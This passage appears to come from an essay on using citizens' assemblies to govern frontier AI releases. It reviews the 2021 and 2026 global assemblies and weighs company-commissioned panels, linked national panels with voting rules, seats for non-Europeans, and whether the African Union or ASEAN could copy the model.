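*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the assembly. Members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six. The local organisations gave them internet access, computers and help with translation, and English was the common language. According to Global Assembly's guide for facilitators, 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end, a higher share than in the 2021–2022 European panels.

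Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. A woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a conflict zone in Central Africa, who did not want to break a curfew, asked the translator to come to their home. Farmers and people with several jobs lost sleep or income. A stipend helps with some of this, but it does not help people who would lose their job if they missed a day's work.

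The discussion was also weaker than the recruitment. Experts mostly spoke in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them. Many members treated facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates, and the quality of translation varied. UNA-UK says that 32% of members did not think climate change was a crisis, but Curato and colleagues found that few statements in the group discussions questioned whether it was real. Some members may have accepted that the climate was changing without calling it a crisis, but the evaluators suspect that the experts narrowed the debate. Members of a panel on AI would need to question the experts directly.

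The assembly produced a declaration for COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had endorsed the project, and its organisers spoke at several events around the summit. But no government or UN body had commissioned it, so nobody had to respond. The question was very broad, and members had not finished their work, so the text presented in Glasgow was an interim draft. Curato and colleagues found "little evidence" that it influenced climate policy.

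The evaluation was not fully independent. Its lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. The evaluators therefore had some reason to be generous, which makes their critical findings more credible. They also chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, whose accounts of hardship are not typical of the whole group.

#### The assembly of 2026

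The second assembly dealt with food and climate. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes a similar lottery, which gave slightly more places to regions threatened by climate change. The assembly's 105 members held 14 three-hour online sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026 and agreed on 22 "calls to action". The members came from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

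This time the organisers had an official partner in Brazil, which chaired the 2025 climate summit. Brazil had launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect a permanent global assembly and local assemblies to the negotiations. A press release, PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), promised ordinary people "a direct, formal role".

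Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on a proposed pact at the next summit, in November 2026. We can infer little about the assembly from this, because climate talks can fail for many reasons. But it illustrates a problem for any global panel, since nearly 200 governments may still have to agree before anything changes, even if the panel's official partner listens.

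#### Power from a company

A global panel could get its power from a developer instead of from governments. Ovadya and colleagues argue that panels can work for populations of any size, and that companies as well as governments can commission them. A developer could promise not to train or release a model without the panel's consent, which would give the panel more control over training than the EU has.

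However, Ovadya and colleagues say that an organization that hands over power must be able to bind itself to the result. A company could do this through a contract or its founding documents. If it only made a public promise, it could break that promise when the panel refused something valuable.

### Linked national panels

Europe could also ask every country's panel the same question. It tried something similar in the European Citizens' Consultations of 2006 and 2007, which involved more than 1,800 people. First, 200 people from across the EU chose three topics, including energy and immigration. National groups of 30 to 200 people then discussed the topics in 27 countries. Five to ten groups met at the same time and exchanged results during their meetings. Finally, 27 people, one from each country, spent two days combining the national reports into one.

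Linked panels would solve several problems for a decision on AI. Members could talk in their own languages, so most countries would need no interpreters. National newspapers could report on a panel in their own country. With 100 members in each country, Malta would have a proper sample of its population instead of two people. Germans who disliked the outcome could at least see what a German panel had thought.

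Holding 27 national panels would cost more, about £25 million at the Scottish price. It would also remove the exchange between people from different countries that Nicolaidis values in a European panel. And in 2007 a handful of people had to summarise what 1,800 had said, which gave them a lot of influence over the result.

A yes-or-no question would avoid the need for a summary, but organisers would need a rule for combining the national panels' answers. They could use the Council's qualified majority rule. An AI release would then need approval from panels in at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Approval from the 20 smallest countries would not be enough, because they have only about a quarter of the EU's people.

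### Seats for people outside Europe

A European panel could instead include some of the people outside the EU whom its decisions would affect. If seats were allocated in proportion to world population, only 11 of 200 members would come from the EU, and European governments would be unlikely to give such a panel power over their market. A more realistic panel might reserve 40 of the 200 seats for people from outside the EU.

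With a 70% threshold for permission, a release would need 140 of the 200 votes. The 160 Europeans could therefore approve it even if all 40 outsiders objected, and the outsiders could block it only if at least 21 Europeans joined them. The outsiders would have some influence in close cases and very little in others.

Votes need not be equal, and Angell and Huseby discuss several ways to weight them in *The All Affected Principle*. One gives people more weight the more a decision affects their interests. This would be difficult to use here because organisers would have to estimate how much a release in Europe affects a Brazilian. Another gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like, which is difficult to apply to a panel that makes only one decision.

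A simpler rule could require a majority of the outsiders as well as 70% of the whole panel for permission, but let the panel refuse without the outsiders' consent. This fits the earlier argument that permission exposes outsiders more than refusal does. But each of the 40 outsiders would represent almost 190 million people, so the choice of those 40 could easily decide the result. The EU's treaties also give the right to take part in its democratic life to EU citizens, which makes a binding vote for outsiders even harder to defend in court than one for Europeans.

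### Could other blocs copy the model?

A regional bloc needs little more than a convening body, money and local partners to hold an advisory panel. The African Union has 55 member states and about 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members and roughly 700 million people. Both have permanent staff who could commission a panel, and the Global Assembly's map lottery would let them recruit in places without reliable registers. Language would be a bigger obstacle, because ASEAN officials work in English and most people chosen by lottery could not.

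Approval power would be much harder to copy, because it needs common laws that bind companies, a regulator to apply them and a court to settle disputes. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its guide to AI governance is voluntary. The African Union's parliament is mainly advisory. The East African Community is closer to the EU model, since it has an assembly that passes laws, a court, and a treaty that puts its laws above national ones. But a frontier developer would lose far less by leaving the East African market than by leaving Europe's.

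These blocs could still take part without any power over developers. If the EU asked a panel how much risk a frontier model should be allowed to create, the African Union could put the same question to its own panel. EU law could require the Commission to publish a reply to both. Africans would then choose who spoke for them and hear the evidence together, which would give them a stronger voice than a few reserved seats in Brussels.
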